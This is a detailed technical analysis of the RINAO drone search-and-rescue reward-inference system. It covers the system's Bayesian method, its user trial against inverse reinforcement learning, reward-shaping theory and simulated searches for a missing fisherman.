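A real sketch has slanting edges, so its outer regions do not line up with the compass directions. The software uses random sampling to estimate how well each label fits each region. If "west" fits 70 per cent of the region beyond a slanting edge, and a cell has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to that region, the region adds 0.63 to the cell's value for "west". The new feature is the sum of these contributions over all regions.

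The reward for a compass direction does not fade with distance, unlike the reward for being close to a trail. A cell three kilometres west of the field is at least as clearly west of it as a cell next to the fence, so "Go west of the field" raises the reward all the way to the edge of the operational area. An operator who means the strip beside the field has to add "near" or draw the strip.

The softmax method needs convex shapes (shapes with no dents), and the 2023 system could handle only those. RINAO accepts polygons with dents and up to twenty corners, cuts them into convex pieces, and gives each cell the highest value it gets from any piece. This works well for "inside", because a cell inside one piece is inside the whole shape, but it can give wrong values for other labels. For example, if the software cuts an L-shaped neighbourhood into a western arm and an eastern foot, a house in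 the arm gets a high value for "west of the neighbourhood" because it lies west of the foot, even though it is in the neighbourhood.

The problem is worse for "outside", because every cell in the arm is outside the foot and almost every cell in the foot is outside the arm. If the software applies the published formula unchanged to an L-shaped no-fly area, nearly the whole area will count as outside itself. Taking the lowest value instead of the highest would fix this label.

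### From points to weights

RINAO then uses Bayes' rule to infer a weight for each feature. To compute the likelihood, it multiplies the logistic probabilities of the points' labels, exp(r)/(1 + exp(r)) for "visit", treating the points as independent. Each weight has a normal prior whose mean and spread depend on what the operator has entered.

| Feature | Mean of the prior | Second number of the prior |
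|---|---|---|
| Map feature, not prioritized | 0 | 10 |
| Statement about a sketched area | 1.5 | 6 |
| Any prioritized feature | 6 | 3 |

Ray and colleagues do not say whether the second number is a variance or a standard deviation. The calculations below treat it as a variance.

Multiplying normal priors by logistic likelihoods gives a distribution with no simple formula, so RINAO uses the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces it with a normal distribution of similar shape. The software searches numerically for the most probable set of weights and uses it as the mean. It then computes a matrix, with one row and one column for each weight, that measures how sharply the log probability curves downwards around that peak. The inverse of this matrix gives the uncertainty of the weights, so a sharper peak means less uncertainty.

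In the worst case, the time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights, so doubling the weights makes the inversion take eight times as long. But an operator who enters nine statements has only 15 weights in total, so the matrix is very small and quick to invert. The 2023 version used the same approximation with convex sketches and took less than a second on an ordinary laptop.

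### One point, one tick

Suppose the operator places a single visit point on a trail, far from every other feature, and ignore for now the allowance that RINAO makes for mistakes. The trail value of the cell is 1, so its reward equals the trail weight w. The logarithm of the probability of w, apart from a constant, is

−w²/20 + ln(exp(w)/(1 + exp(w)))

It peaks where the pull of the prior towards zero balances the push of the point:

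w/10 = 1/(1 + exp(w))

At w = 1.63 both sides are about 0.163, so one point moves the trail weight from 0 to about 1.6. With n such points, the right-hand side becomes n/(1 + exp(w)).

| Visit points on trails | Trail weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 4.7 |
| 243 | 6.0 |

Each further point adds less information, because the model already predicts its label. At a weight of 6, a trail cell has a 99.75 per cent chance of a "visit" label, so another visit point on a trail adds little.

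If the operator selects trails as a priority, the weight is 6 before they place any points. That one tap moves the weight as far as about 240 visit points would, though the exact number depends on how we read the priors. If the second number in each prior is a standard deviation, one point moves the weight to 3.4 and about 24 points move it to 6. Under either reading, a tap moves the weight further than all the points an operator in a hurry is likely to place.

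Much of RINAO's saving in data therefore comes from numbers its designers chose. The operator's tap specifies which feature matters, but the 6 comes from Ray and colleagues, who tuned the priors by hand on data from the 2023 study and from pilot sessions. The operator at the command post can give sparse input because earlier users supplied some of the data. Ray and colleagues also count only map points when they measure how much data is needed, so a priority worth hundreds of points adds nothing to the count.

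The designers' choice will sometimes be wrong for a particular operator. Someone who finds trails only slightly more useful than streams gets weights of 6 and 0 by selecting only trails, or 6 and 6 by selecting both. There is no setting in between, although points can adjust the balance afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian form of IRL could also start from the same priors, and would then presumably need fewer demonstrations too.

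The Laplace approximation also introduces an error when there are few points. After one visit point, the true distribution of the trail weight has a longer tail towards high values. Its mean is 2.2, but the approximation puts the mean at the peak, 1.6. The approximation's standard deviation is 2.1, down from 3.2 before the point, so the trail weight could still easily be zero or 4.

### What a few well-placed points can do

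Points are much better at showing which features matter than at setting large weights. If the visit point lies on a trail with a stream 100 metres away, the model assigns weights in proportion to the feature values, 1.5 for trails and 0.6 for streams. Adding a second visit point, on a trail with no water nearby, raises the trail weight to 2.1 and lowers the stream weight to 0.4, because trails alone now explain both choices fairly well.

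Ray described the idea to the magazine Aerospace America with an example from SAFARI, a related search program. An operator marks four places to visit and two to avoid, and the software infers that the operator wants open trails far from buildings. The RINAO model does this too. Suppose the four visit points are on open trails away from buildings, one avoid point is on a trail next to a building, and the other is on a trail under trees. The inferred weights are then 1.6 for trails and −2.6 for both structures and tree canopy. These weights give every location on the map a score, such as 1.6 for an open trail and −1.0 for a wooded one.

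They can do so only because every point gives information about a listed feature. A visit point in a meadow, 500 metres from the nearest trail and farther from everything else, raises the trail weight by only 0.03. The marked cell's reward stays practically zero because the model has no separate term for the operator having marked a place. An operator who has heard of a campsite in the meadow would have to sketch a small area around it and add "Go inside", which is worth 1.5 from the start.

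The model's uncertainty about the meadow would also be almost zero, because the model is uncertain only about the weights, and the weights make almost no difference where all the feature values are close to zero. Ray and colleagues call the reward map uncertainty-aware, which is true for the listed features, but the map does not account for the possibility that the operator cares about something not on the list.

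### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes tap the wrong button, or place a point for reasons that no feature captures. RINAO therefore assumes that a point has the intended label with a probability of 0.9:

P("visit") = 0.9 × exp(r)/(1 + exp(r)) + 0.1 × 1/(1 + exp(r))

The probability of a "visit" label stays between 10 and 90 per cent, whatever the cell's reward. This makes little difference for a single visit point, which gives a trail weight of 1.5 instead of 1.6. Reaching a weight of 6 would take about 273 points instead of 243.

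The allowance for accidental points matters a great deal when the operator contradicts a priority. Suppose trails are a priority and the operator then places an avoid point on one. The trail weight drops from 6 to 3.1 without the allowance but only to 5.94 with it, because the point is much more likely to be an accident than a change of mind about trails.

| Avoid points on prioritized trails | Trail weight, no allowance | Trail weight, accuracy of 0.9 |
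|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

With four avoid points, the most probable weight falls abruptly to 0.5, since four slips in a row are less plausible. But the distribution now has a second, lower peak at about 5.7, and a numerical search that starts from the prior's mean of 6 would climb that nearer peak and stop there. The operator would then see almost no change after four corrections. Removing trails from the priorities works immediately, provided the operator understands that the large weight comes from that priority.

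### From reports about the target to instructions

RINAO takes its method for turning sketches and labels into probabilities from *HARPS* (Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing), in which Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) had people help a simulated drone catch a moving target in an area of one square kilometre. The operator watched camera feeds, sketched landmarks on a map, and sent statements such as "The target is north of the farm" or "The target is not inside the trees". The drone could also ask yes-or-no questions of the same form.

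These statements were evidence about where the target was. They updated the drone's belief state but did not change the reward, which was 100 for getting within 75 metres of the target, −1 for asking a question and 0 otherwise. Both systems have the same softmax function but use its output differently. For example, the probability of "west" is 88 per cent for a cell 100 metres west of the square field and 26 per cent for a cell 50 metres inside its western edge.

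| | HARPS: "The target is west of the field" | RINAO: "Go west of the field" |
|---|---|---|
| What the number changes | The probability that the target is in the cell | The reward for visiting the cell |
| Cell west of the field | From 50% to 77%, if the target is in one of the two cells | 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.32 |
| Cell inside the field | From 50% to 23% | 0.26 × 1.5 = 0.39 |
| After the drone looks and finds nothing | The probability falls | The inferred weight stays the same |

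Burks and colleagues tested HARPS with 36 people. When people could both volunteer statements and answer questions, the drone caught the target in 97 per cent of runs, against fewer than half without a person. Participants who did badly often tried to direct the drone to places they wanted it to visit, a kind of input the system did not offer. One participant knowingly gave false information to steer the drone away from a town it kept returning to. Burks and colleagues note that a truthful "The target is not in the town" would have worked just as well, but the participant evidently thought in terms of where the drone should go.

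Operators can do this directly with RINAO's "Go" and "Don't go" statements, but RINAO has no input for a sighting. If a ground team hears a shout from the northern valley, the operator can only enter it as a preference for that valley. The preference remains until someone deletes it, even after the drone has searched the valley and found nothing.

The change of purpose also means that sketches add less work for the planner. In HARPS, every sketch added questions the drone could ask, so its planner had more options to consider. Three of the four runs with the most sketches ended in failure, and the drone repeated its routes. In RINAO, a statement adds one weight to the inference without giving the planner more options.

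HARPS also has an accuracy parameter, for statements and answers. In simulations that varied the person's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed, the drone did slightly better on average when it underestimated the person's accuracy than when it overestimated it. This gives some support to a cautious setting, but it may not carry over to RINAO, where the parameter applies only to points and too much caution makes a priority hard to correct.

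### What RINAO takes for granted

The method needs mapped terrain, which Ray and colleagues (2023) describe as its main limitation. They suggest that the drone might recognize features from the air instead.

The linear reward also cannot make one preference depend on another, because it only adds them together. Suppose an operator wants to search trails only in the southern valley, because another team is already covering the northern one. The operator selects trails as a priority and adds "Go inside the southern valley". A trail in the southern valley then scores 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, a trail in the northern valley scores 6, and a spot in the southern valley far from any trail scores only 1.5. No choice of weights for these two features would let the operator express "trails, but only in the southern valley". The operator can instead draw the operational area around the southern valley, which leaves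 the planner no other trails to choose from.

RINAO also doesn't store the operator's preferences between inferences. Each time the operator saves, it recalculates the weights using only the inputs currently on the map. Ray and colleagues chose this design because a mission can change at any time, for example when a ground team suddenly needs support. It also means that deleting a mistaken point removes its effect completely. However, an operator whose idea of "near" differs from the software's definition will meet the same mismatch on every mission. Ray and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn such habits from each user.

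Finally, the operator cannot specify the order in which the drone should search. An operator might tell a colleague to "check the campsite, then follow the stream up the valley," but RINAO can only record that both places matter. Giving the campsite a higher reward may bring the drone there sooner, because the planner discounts later rewards. But the planner will then also treat the campsite as worth more than the stream, so if the battery allows only one of them, the drone will skip the stream even if the operator cares about both equally.

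## The trial with ten rescue experts: the interface against inverse reinforcement learning

Ray and colleagues tested RINAO with ten public-safety experts, using Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin IRL algorithm as the baseline. The experts were 22 to 79 years old and had 1 to 60 years of experience, with a median of 13.5. All had completed basic training, and each had qualified as a drone pilot or taken a course in managing search and rescue incidents. They all worked on the 39-square-kilometre Indian Peaks search.

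The trial tested whether RINAO's inferred reward matches the expert's preferences better than IRL's, and whether RINAO needs less data and computing time.

### One session on a tablet

Each expert worked one-to-one with a researcher, who demonstrated the interface, let the expert try it out and then presented the scenario. The search area was already outlined and divided into cells 100 metres wide. The expert entered points, priorities and statements, looked at the reward map and revised the inputs until satisfied.

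The expert then began the tests by writing down and ranking the features that mattered. Using a separate application, the expert drew an ideal flight from each of four launch sites, then added more flights that they thought would cover the area well enough for a hasty search. Finally, the expert compared pairs of flights, rated 21 locations and filled in the SUS questionnaire.

The IRL algorithm learned from drawn flights. It received the same map features and the same statements about sketched areas as RINAO, but did not use points or priorities. Ray and colleagues ran it separately for each launch site and averaged the four sets of weights.

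IRL and two of the tests need a planner, which Ray and colleagues modelled on the video game Pac-Man. The drone moves to one of eight neighbouring cells, collects each cell's reward only on the first visit and stops after 50 moves, or 5 to 7 kilometres. There is no victim to find, so the flight depends entirely on the inferred reward. Computing an exact solution is infeasible because the state includes every cell already visited. The planner therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move, and the flight it finds may not be the best one.

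### Five tests of agreement

Four of the tests come from earlier work on the reverse problem, in which a person tries to understand a robot's reward. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed asking the person to describe the robot's reward in four ways and comparing the answers with the real one. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) then tested the measures with human subjects. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports that a factor analysis, which identifies measures that rise and fall together, produced two components, feature alignment (the similarity of the features and weights) and policy alignment (the similarity of the resulting behaviour).

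Ray and colleagues used all four measures and added a rating of locations.

| Test | What the expert did | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Wrote down the features that mattered and ranked them | Share of features and rankings in common with the method's |
| Feature ranking | Ranked the relevant features on a list of the six map features and the expert's own statements | The same |
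| Preference choice | Chose the better flight in 12 pairs, or answered "unsure" | Share of choices that matched the inferred reward |
| Best demonstration | Drew an ideal flight from each launch site | Inferred reward of the expert's flight as a share of that of the planner's flight |
| Location rating | Rated 21 locations from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit) | Squared differences from the method's ratings, divided by the method's variance |

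The first two tests count features and pairwise rankings together. Ray and colleagues give the example of a user who values trails and streams, with trails first, and an algorithm that finds trails, streams and woods important, in that order. The user's answer contains three items: trails, streams, and "trails above streams". The algorithm's answer contains six items, the three features and the three pairwise rankings among them. The two answers contain six distinct items in total and have three in common, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

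Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, note that these measures can show either how well an agent has learned a person's reward or how well a person has understood the agent's. The order of the sessions makes the two hard to separate, because every expert took the tests after revising a RINAO map until it looked right. Some noticed streams and gullies on the map that they had not known about. If the map changed what they wanted, RINAO's scores would rise even if the algorithm had not inferred their reward any better.

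The experts had no IRL map to correct, so part of any advantage for RINAO may come from the feedback rather than from the points and priorities.

### The results

Higher values are better in the first four rows and lower values in the others. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

| Measure | RINAO | IRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
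| Free response | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Feature ranking | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Preference choice | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Best demonstration | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Location error | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |
| Computing time | 1.74 s | 13.97 s | not given |
| Map points, as a share of IRL's | 1.6% | 100% | not given |

Ray and colleagues conclude that RINAO's alignment is equal to or better than that of IRL. Its average is better on all five alignment measures, but only two of the differences have a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. Testing five measures also makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. A common correction divides the limit by the number of measures, which lowers it to 0.01, and only the difference in free response has a p-value below that.

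That difference is only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is statistically significant because the test measures how consistently the ten differences favour one method. A p-value of 0.0098 means that, barring ties, eight or nine of the ten favoured the same method. RINAO probably has a real advantage here, but it is too small to matter to a drone operator.

The other three differences do not show that the methods are equally good either. With only ten people, the trial could easily miss a moderate advantage for either one, and Ray and colleagues warn that the sample limits how far the results generalize.

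### Agreement about features

Both methods did badly on free response. Ray and colleagues blame short lists, which averaged 6.3 features, and some misunderstanding of the question. One expert listed "footprints", which no map database contains. The most common features missing from the database were peaks and ridges.

Missing a feature lowers the score sharply in this test. Suppose an expert lists trails, streams and ridges, in that order, and the algorithm finds only trails and streams, in the same order. It scores only 0.5, because it matches just three of the six items in the expert's list.

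The feature-ranking test avoids this problem by giving the expert a list. The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.39 on it. Ray and colleagues suggest that both can match people's weightings adequately, but they do not report what a random ranking would score. If an expert ranks all six map features and an algorithm puts the same six in random order, all the features match and so do about half of the 15 pairwise rankings, for an average score of about 0.49. If the expert leaves one feature blank, the random order scores about 0.39, and with two blank, about 0.30.

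These figures are only a rough guide to the trial, because the experts' own statements also counted as features and the paper does not specify how large a weight made a feature relevant. Still, the real scores are too close to the random ones to show clearly that either method can rank features.

The test also compares only the sizes of the weights and ignores their signs. If an expert wants above all to avoid buildings and a method gives buildings the largest positive weight, the test counts the two as agreeing about buildings, even though that weight would make the drone fly straight to them.

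The worksheets may also be an imperfect record of what the experts wanted. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature survey, discusses an experiment in which Siebert and colleagues estimated people's values from the reasons they gave, and found that adding their choices improved the estimates only slightly. The survey suggests that the values behind people's choices may differ from the ones they report. If so, a method could match an expert's ranking and still plan flights that the expert dislikes, so behaviour is worth testing separately.

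### Agreement about flights

The best-demonstration score is

1 − (R(planner's flight) − R(expert's flight)) / R(planner's flight)

which is simply the expert's reward divided by the planner's. In Sanneman and Shah's original version, R is the robot's true reward, so the score shows how good the person's flight really is. Nobody knows the expert's true reward in the rescue trial, so Ray and colleagues used the reward that each method had inferred. RINAO's 0.45 and IRL's 0.38 are therefore measurements with two different rulers.

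A method can get a perfect score without learning anything. If it gives every cell the same positive reward, all flights through 50 different cells have the same total reward, so any such flight the expert draws scores 1.

Smaller shifts also change the score. Suppose the expert's flight is worth 4.5 and the planner's is worth 10, for a score of 0.45. If both flights visit 50 cells, adding 0.5 to every cell's reward raises the value of each flight by about 9.2 after discounting. The score rises to 0.71, although the ranking of 50-cell flights stays the same. RINAO adds a similar constant whenever an expert draws a no-fly area, because almost every cell outside the area gets the reward for being outside it. The trial's scores are too low for this effect to have dominated, but it may explain some of the difference between the methods.

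The discount also lowers the scores of sensible flights. Ray and colleagues had asked for flights that went as far as the aircraft could go, but with a discount of 0.95 per move, about 70 per cent of the total weight over 50 moves falls on the first 20 cells. An expert who crosses two kilometres of unremarkable ground to reach the southern valley can add little to the score on arrival, while the planner can stay near the launch site and collect the reward there.

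One way around these problems is to compare rankings of flights instead of their rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose such a measure in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, and it needs no true reward. The preference test in the rescue trial also compared rankings, and the trial's researchers asked the experts directly which of two flights they preferred. They designed the pairs to present conflicts, such as following a trail in one direction or a stream in the other. They counted a method as unsure if its rewards for the two flights were within 1 per cent of each other.

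RINAO matched about seven of every 12 choices and IRL about six. A coin toss would match half if nobody was ever unsure, so RINAO did little better than chance and IRL no better. This is probably the fairest of the four borrowed tests, and it gives little reason to trust either method's reward map in a close decision.

Ray and colleagues also show some of the flights. From one launch site, the flight planned with IRL's weights followed a trail into an area that expert 2 had marked as no-fly, while RINAO's stayed on permitted trails and avoided roads. RINAO starts the weight for staying outside a no-fly area at 6, whereas IRL has to learn it from the drawn flights. For expert 8, the IRL flight kept to the trail, and the RINAO flight also explored a nearby ravine.

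Expert 7's case is harder to explain. This expert drew three flights into the upper valley from one launch site, but both methods sent the drone to the lower valley, which the expert had prioritized. Averaging across the launch sites may explain why IRL, which had learned from drawn flights, did not reproduce these. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the policies from a single run of their algorithm, not to a planner that uses the average weights from four runs.

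### The location error

RINAO has its clearest advantage on the location rating. To compare a reward map with an expert's ratings, Ray and colleagues sorted the cells by inferred reward and divided them into quarters, rating the lowest quarter −1 and the highest 2. This makes the two scales comparable, but it marks a quarter of the area as places to avoid even if the expert has nothing to avoid.

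The error is then

e = Σ (method's rating − expert's rating)² / variance, summed over the 21 locations

The variance is the method's own uncertainty about the reward of the location, so a less certain method gets a lower error for the same mistakes. For example, a method that is one step off at all 21 locations has an error of 2.1 if the variance is 10, but about 0.5 if the variance is 40.

A score should take uncertainty into account, because an error reported with high uncertainty should count less than a confident one. Such scores usually also include a penalty for uncertainty itself, for example by scoring each location with squared error/variance + ln(variance). The trial's formula has no such penalty.

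The two variances also come from different sources. RINAO's variance comes from its probability distribution over the weights. Maximum-margin IRL has no such distribution, so Ray and colleagues used the variance of the weights it inferred. If the trial's version kept Abbeel and Ng's limit of 1 on the length of the weight vector, the IRL reward of a cell can vary only a little.

The cell in the first worked example, 50 metres from a trail and probably inside the southern valley, has a reward variance of about 10 under RINAO's priors, although points and priorities reduce this. Under IRL the variance could hardly exceed 2. The same one-step mistake would then add 0.1 to RINAO's error and at least 0.5 to IRL's, so RINAO could score better on this test even with a less accurate map.

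The published averages are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A single one-step mistake in that cell would add four times RINAO's reported average for all 21 locations. If the second numbers in RINAO's priors are standard deviations, the variance is about 80, and two such mistakes would still account for the whole average. Either RINAO's ratings were almost perfect, which would be surprising given its other scores, or the published figures involve some further scaling. Ray and colleagues do not report the raw differences between the ratings, which would show which map was more accurate.

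The p-value of 0.02 also slightly overstates the evidence for RINAO. The test assumes that the two sets of errors came from different groups of people, but the same ten experts supplied both. With the published standard deviations, 0.041 for RINAO and 0.029 for IRL, a two-sided version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.03, and a one-sided version, which tests only whether RINAO is better, gives 0.02. RINAO's standard deviation is larger than its average error, so a few experts probably had much larger errors than the rest.

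Ray and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the methods handle uncertainty, and that the four borrowed tests may be inadequate because they do not account for it. The first suggestion is plausible, but it would explain the result even if RINAO's map were no more accurate than IRL's.

### Six points or 190

The ten experts used RINAO in very different ways. Expert 1 entered one statement, two priorities and six visit points, and would have preferred to plan specific flights in more detail. Expert 2 entered nine statements, ten priorities and 190 points. Expert 3 assumed a launch site and placed points as waypoints. Expert 9 marked places that tend to attract lost people, revised the inputs 17 times and still thought about starting again.

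The experts used three different inputs to order the drone to search the southern valley. Some told it to go inside that valley, one told it not to go inside the northern valley, and another drew a no-fly area over the northern valley. Ray and colleagues explain that the algorithm treats these inputs equally, but the inputs produce different reward maps. A prioritized "Go inside the southern valley" adds about 6 to the reward of each cell in that valley. The no-fly area adds about 6 to every cell outside the northern valley, including ridges and car parks that nobody asked the drone to search.

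Two experts found it confusing to have several ways to say the same thing. This also shows in the SUS, where the experts' answers varied most on the statement about inconsistency. The average SUS score was 73, five points above the average for other systems. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher is better, the experts gave RINAO 3.4 for not needing a technical person's support but only 2.4 for feeling confident. Most had used it for less than an hour. Ray and colleagues expect that more training would help, and point out that rescuers normally spend dozens of hours learning to use a drone.

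The experts rated only RINAO, so the score cannot show that the interface is easier to use than drawing flights. They also had a researcher beside them to explain it, and a rescuer at a command post would not have that help.

### Less data, but perhaps not less work

The trial's most striking figure is how much less data RINAO used than IRL. Data was measured in map points, though, and a long flight drawn in one movement contains many points. Expert 2 placed 190 separate points and selected ten priorities for RINAO but drew only 14 flights for IRL, so this expert performed about 14 times as many actions for RINAO.

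Expert 1's eight points and priorities probably took less work than drawing flights from four launch sites. It is unclear which case is more typical, because the paper does not compare how long people spent on each kind of input or how demanding they found it. A workload questionnaire would have been practical, since Sanneman and colleagues used one, NASA-TLX, in their experiments alongside some of the same alignment measures.

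The computing times are easier to interpret because both programs were written in the same language and ran on an ordinary laptop. RINAO was eight times as fast as IRL. The difference adds up when people revise their inputs. Over 17 revisions, expert 9 would have waited a total of about 30 seconds for RINAO and four minutes for IRL, at their average speeds.

### Whether IRL had a fair chance

Ray and colleagues chose a 2004 algorithm as the baseline because, like RINAO, it infers a weight for each feature. But Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method handles imperfect demonstrations better, and Bayesian IRL could have used RINAO's hand-tuned priors. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that RINAO has settings that need tuning by hand, but say the baseline has significantly more and relies on more assumptions about behaviour.

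The instructions may have hurt IRL more than the choice of algorithm did. Following them, the experts drew additional flights to cover the area adequately. Someone who has sent one flight along the trail will sensibly send the next along the stream and a third through the woods, because the trail no longer needs searching. But IRL treats each flight as a separate attempt to collect the most reward. From these three, it would infer that the expert cares about trails, streams and woods almost equally, even if the order of the flights shows a clear preference. This could explain why IRL did worst with expert 2, who drew the most flights.

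RINAO's designers could fairly answer that searchers do think this way, and that a method that gives wrong results because of it is unsuitable for the job. One expert said, "It's hard to choose a single flight path that I would follow." Ray and colleagues explain that operators adjust their route as they go, depending on the terrain and how the aircraft performs over it. An expert with no particular route in mind can still draw one when asked, but many of its turns will be arbitrary, and IRL will fit its weights to those turns too.

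## What the planner does with the inferred map: simulated searches and a field test

Ray and colleagues studied in simulation whether an inferred reward map helps a drone find a victim. The later trial with the ten experts could not show this because it had no victim. The simulations used the 2023 system, whose planner adds the operator's map to its own reward for finding the victim.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

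In the RINAO paper, Ray and colleagues call this addition reward shaping. The best-known theorem about shaping covers a different kind of addition, one that makes no difference to the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential* Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number. For a move from state s to state s′, the planner receives the extra reward

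F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that a policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it.

This follows from adding up the extra rewards over a flight. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. After n moves, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. If it does end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because they all start in the same place.

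Suppose the map gives trail cells a value of 2 and meadow cells 0, with γ = 0.95. A drone flies from the meadow onto a trail, follows it for one more cell and returns to the meadow.

| Move | Map used as a potential | After discounting | Map value paid directly | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow to trail | 0.95 × 2 − 0 = 1.90 | 1.90 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Trail to trail | 0.95 × 2 − 2 = −0.10 | −0.095 | 2 | 1.90 |
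| Trail to meadow | 0.95 × 0 − 2 = −2.00 | −1.805 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **0.00** | | **3.90** |

With the map as a potential, the detour earns nothing overall. An operator could mark trails all morning without changing which flight is best.

Designers use potentials to help a program learn faster by rewarding progress towards a distant goal. Other kinds of extra reward can teach the program the wrong behaviour. For example, a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the extra reward on every lap. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) suggest checking, in problems without discounting, that the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero.

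Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make the planner choose a policy that is worse under the original reward, unless we know more about the MDP.

The operator's map is one of these other changes. It gives the value of a cell itself as reward, which *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, calls direct reward shaping. The 2023 planner gives this reward only on the first visit to a cell, but that does not turn the map into a potential. Even without discounting, when the reward for a new cell resembles a change in potential because it equals the increase in the total collected so far, the theorem would require that total to be subtracted when the drone lands, and the planner does not subtract it.

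The map is meant to change the policy, since the operator wants the drone to search the southern valley even if the drone's own reward gives no reason to prefer it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the map won't make the drone worse at finding the victim. Whether it does depends on the relative size of the rewards.

### How much finding the victim must be worth

The planner's reward has three terms: −1 for every time step, 1,000 for finding the victim, and the map value of each cell on its first visit. Ray and colleagues require the reward for finding the victim to exceed the highest value on the map, which is necessary but not sufficient.

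Suppose the drone knows which cell the victim is in. It can go there now, or first use one move to visit a new trail cell with a map value of 6, which is worth 5 after the time penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two options compare as follows.

| Reward for finding the victim | Go to the victim now | Visit the trail cell first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 + 95 = 100 |
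| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 + 950 = 955 |

A reward of 10 is higher than anything on the map, yet the drone visits the trail cell first. It then faces the same choice again, and keeps putting off the rescue as long as there are new trail cells nearby.

The required reward rises further when the drone doesn't know where the victim is, because the planner multiplies the reward by the probability of finding somebody. The simulated search area has 2,596 cells. If the victim is equally likely to be in any of them, a reward of 1,000 is worth only about 0.4 per cell, far less than the 6 for the operator's trail cell. A cell is worth more than the trail cell once the probability of finding the victim there exceeds 0.6 per cent. With a reward of 10, the probability would have to exceed 60 per cent.

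With a reward of 1,000, the operator's map therefore guides the drone while the planner has little information, and a sighting quickly outweighs the map. The balance still depends on how much the operator enters. In RINAO, a cell that fully matched ten prioritized features would be worth about 60, so the planner would need a probability of 6 per cent elsewhere before it searched there instead.

### Planning around a hidden victim

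The planner's state contains the positions of the drone and the victim, the remaining battery and a record of the cells already visited. The victim does not move, and the drone can detect the victim only from within one cell. Its report then gives the correct cell with 80 per cent probability, and otherwise may give a neighbouring one. The model omits the false alarms that deer or sun-warmed rocks elsewhere on the map would cause with a real infrared camera.

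Even without the record of visited cells, there are about 6.7 million combinations of drone and victim positions, each with up to 1,000 battery levels. The planner therefore works *online*, as in the later trial, choosing each move during the flight by Monte Carlo tree search. Because the victim's position is unknown, each simulated flight draws one from the belief state and uses simulated observations. The drone makes the move with the best average result, updates the belief state with the real observation and repeats the search.

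Ray and colleagues chose to keep the operator's map separate from the estimate of the victim's position, so that the planner stays uncertain about where the victim is while it follows the operator's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Time-Critical Wilderness Search And Rescue Using Drones* (2024) describes a drone planner that instead starts from a map of where the victim may be. It rewards the drone for the probability in areas its camera sees for the first time and penalizes it for revisiting areas it has already seen.

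Separate maps let the operator send the drone somewhere for a reason other than finding the victim there, such as checking a trail junction for footprints. But many preferences are guesses about where the victim is. Once the drone has passed over a marked valley, the valley's map reward is gone, and the planner has no record that the operator thought the victim was most likely to be there. If the camera missed the victim under the trees, the planner may assign little reward to going back.

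### Two thousand searches for a fisherman

The simulations use a different incident, in which a middle-aged man who often goes fly-fishing has not come home from a day trip to Walker Ranch, an open space in Boulder County. His vehicle is at the southern trailhead. Five members of the Boulder Emergency Squad, the volunteer team Ray belongs to, marked up a paper map of the area. They were 24 to 61 years old, and each was a drone pilot or had additional qualifications in managing searches. A researcher steered them towards suitable inputs when necessary.

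Ray and colleagues first checked the inferred maps using the same measure of location error as in the later trial. The average error was 0.015 for the inferred maps and 2.4 for random ratings. Part of this gap comes from dividing by the variance, which was only 1 for the random ratings. With a variance of 10, which is plausible for an inferred reward, the random ratings would have scored 0.24, still much worse than the inferred maps.

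A random rating on this four-point scale has an expected squared error of between 1.5 and 3.5 for a single location, so a random score of 2.4 must be an average over the 21 locations, although the published formula is a sum. The location errors in the later 2026 trial are probably averages too, which would help to explain why they are so small.

The inferred weights averaged 0.93 across the five maps in a test of how well they ranked the features worth visiting, where a perfect score is 1. Random weights averaged 0.71.

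The researchers ran the planner 100 times from each of four launch sites with each rescuer's map, for a total of 2,000 simulated searches. They drew the victim's position from a model informed by the squad's chief, Andy Amalfitano. The baseline represents the automatic modes available on current drones. It flies the shortest path through the rescuer's visit points, then covers each sketched area in parallel lines, and finally covers the whole map the same way.

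| Rescuer | Victim found, planner | Victim found, baseline | Reward per step, planner | Reward per step, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.3% | 54.8% | 4.56 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 54.5% | 23.3% | 2.05 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 46.3% | 4.72 | 0.173 |
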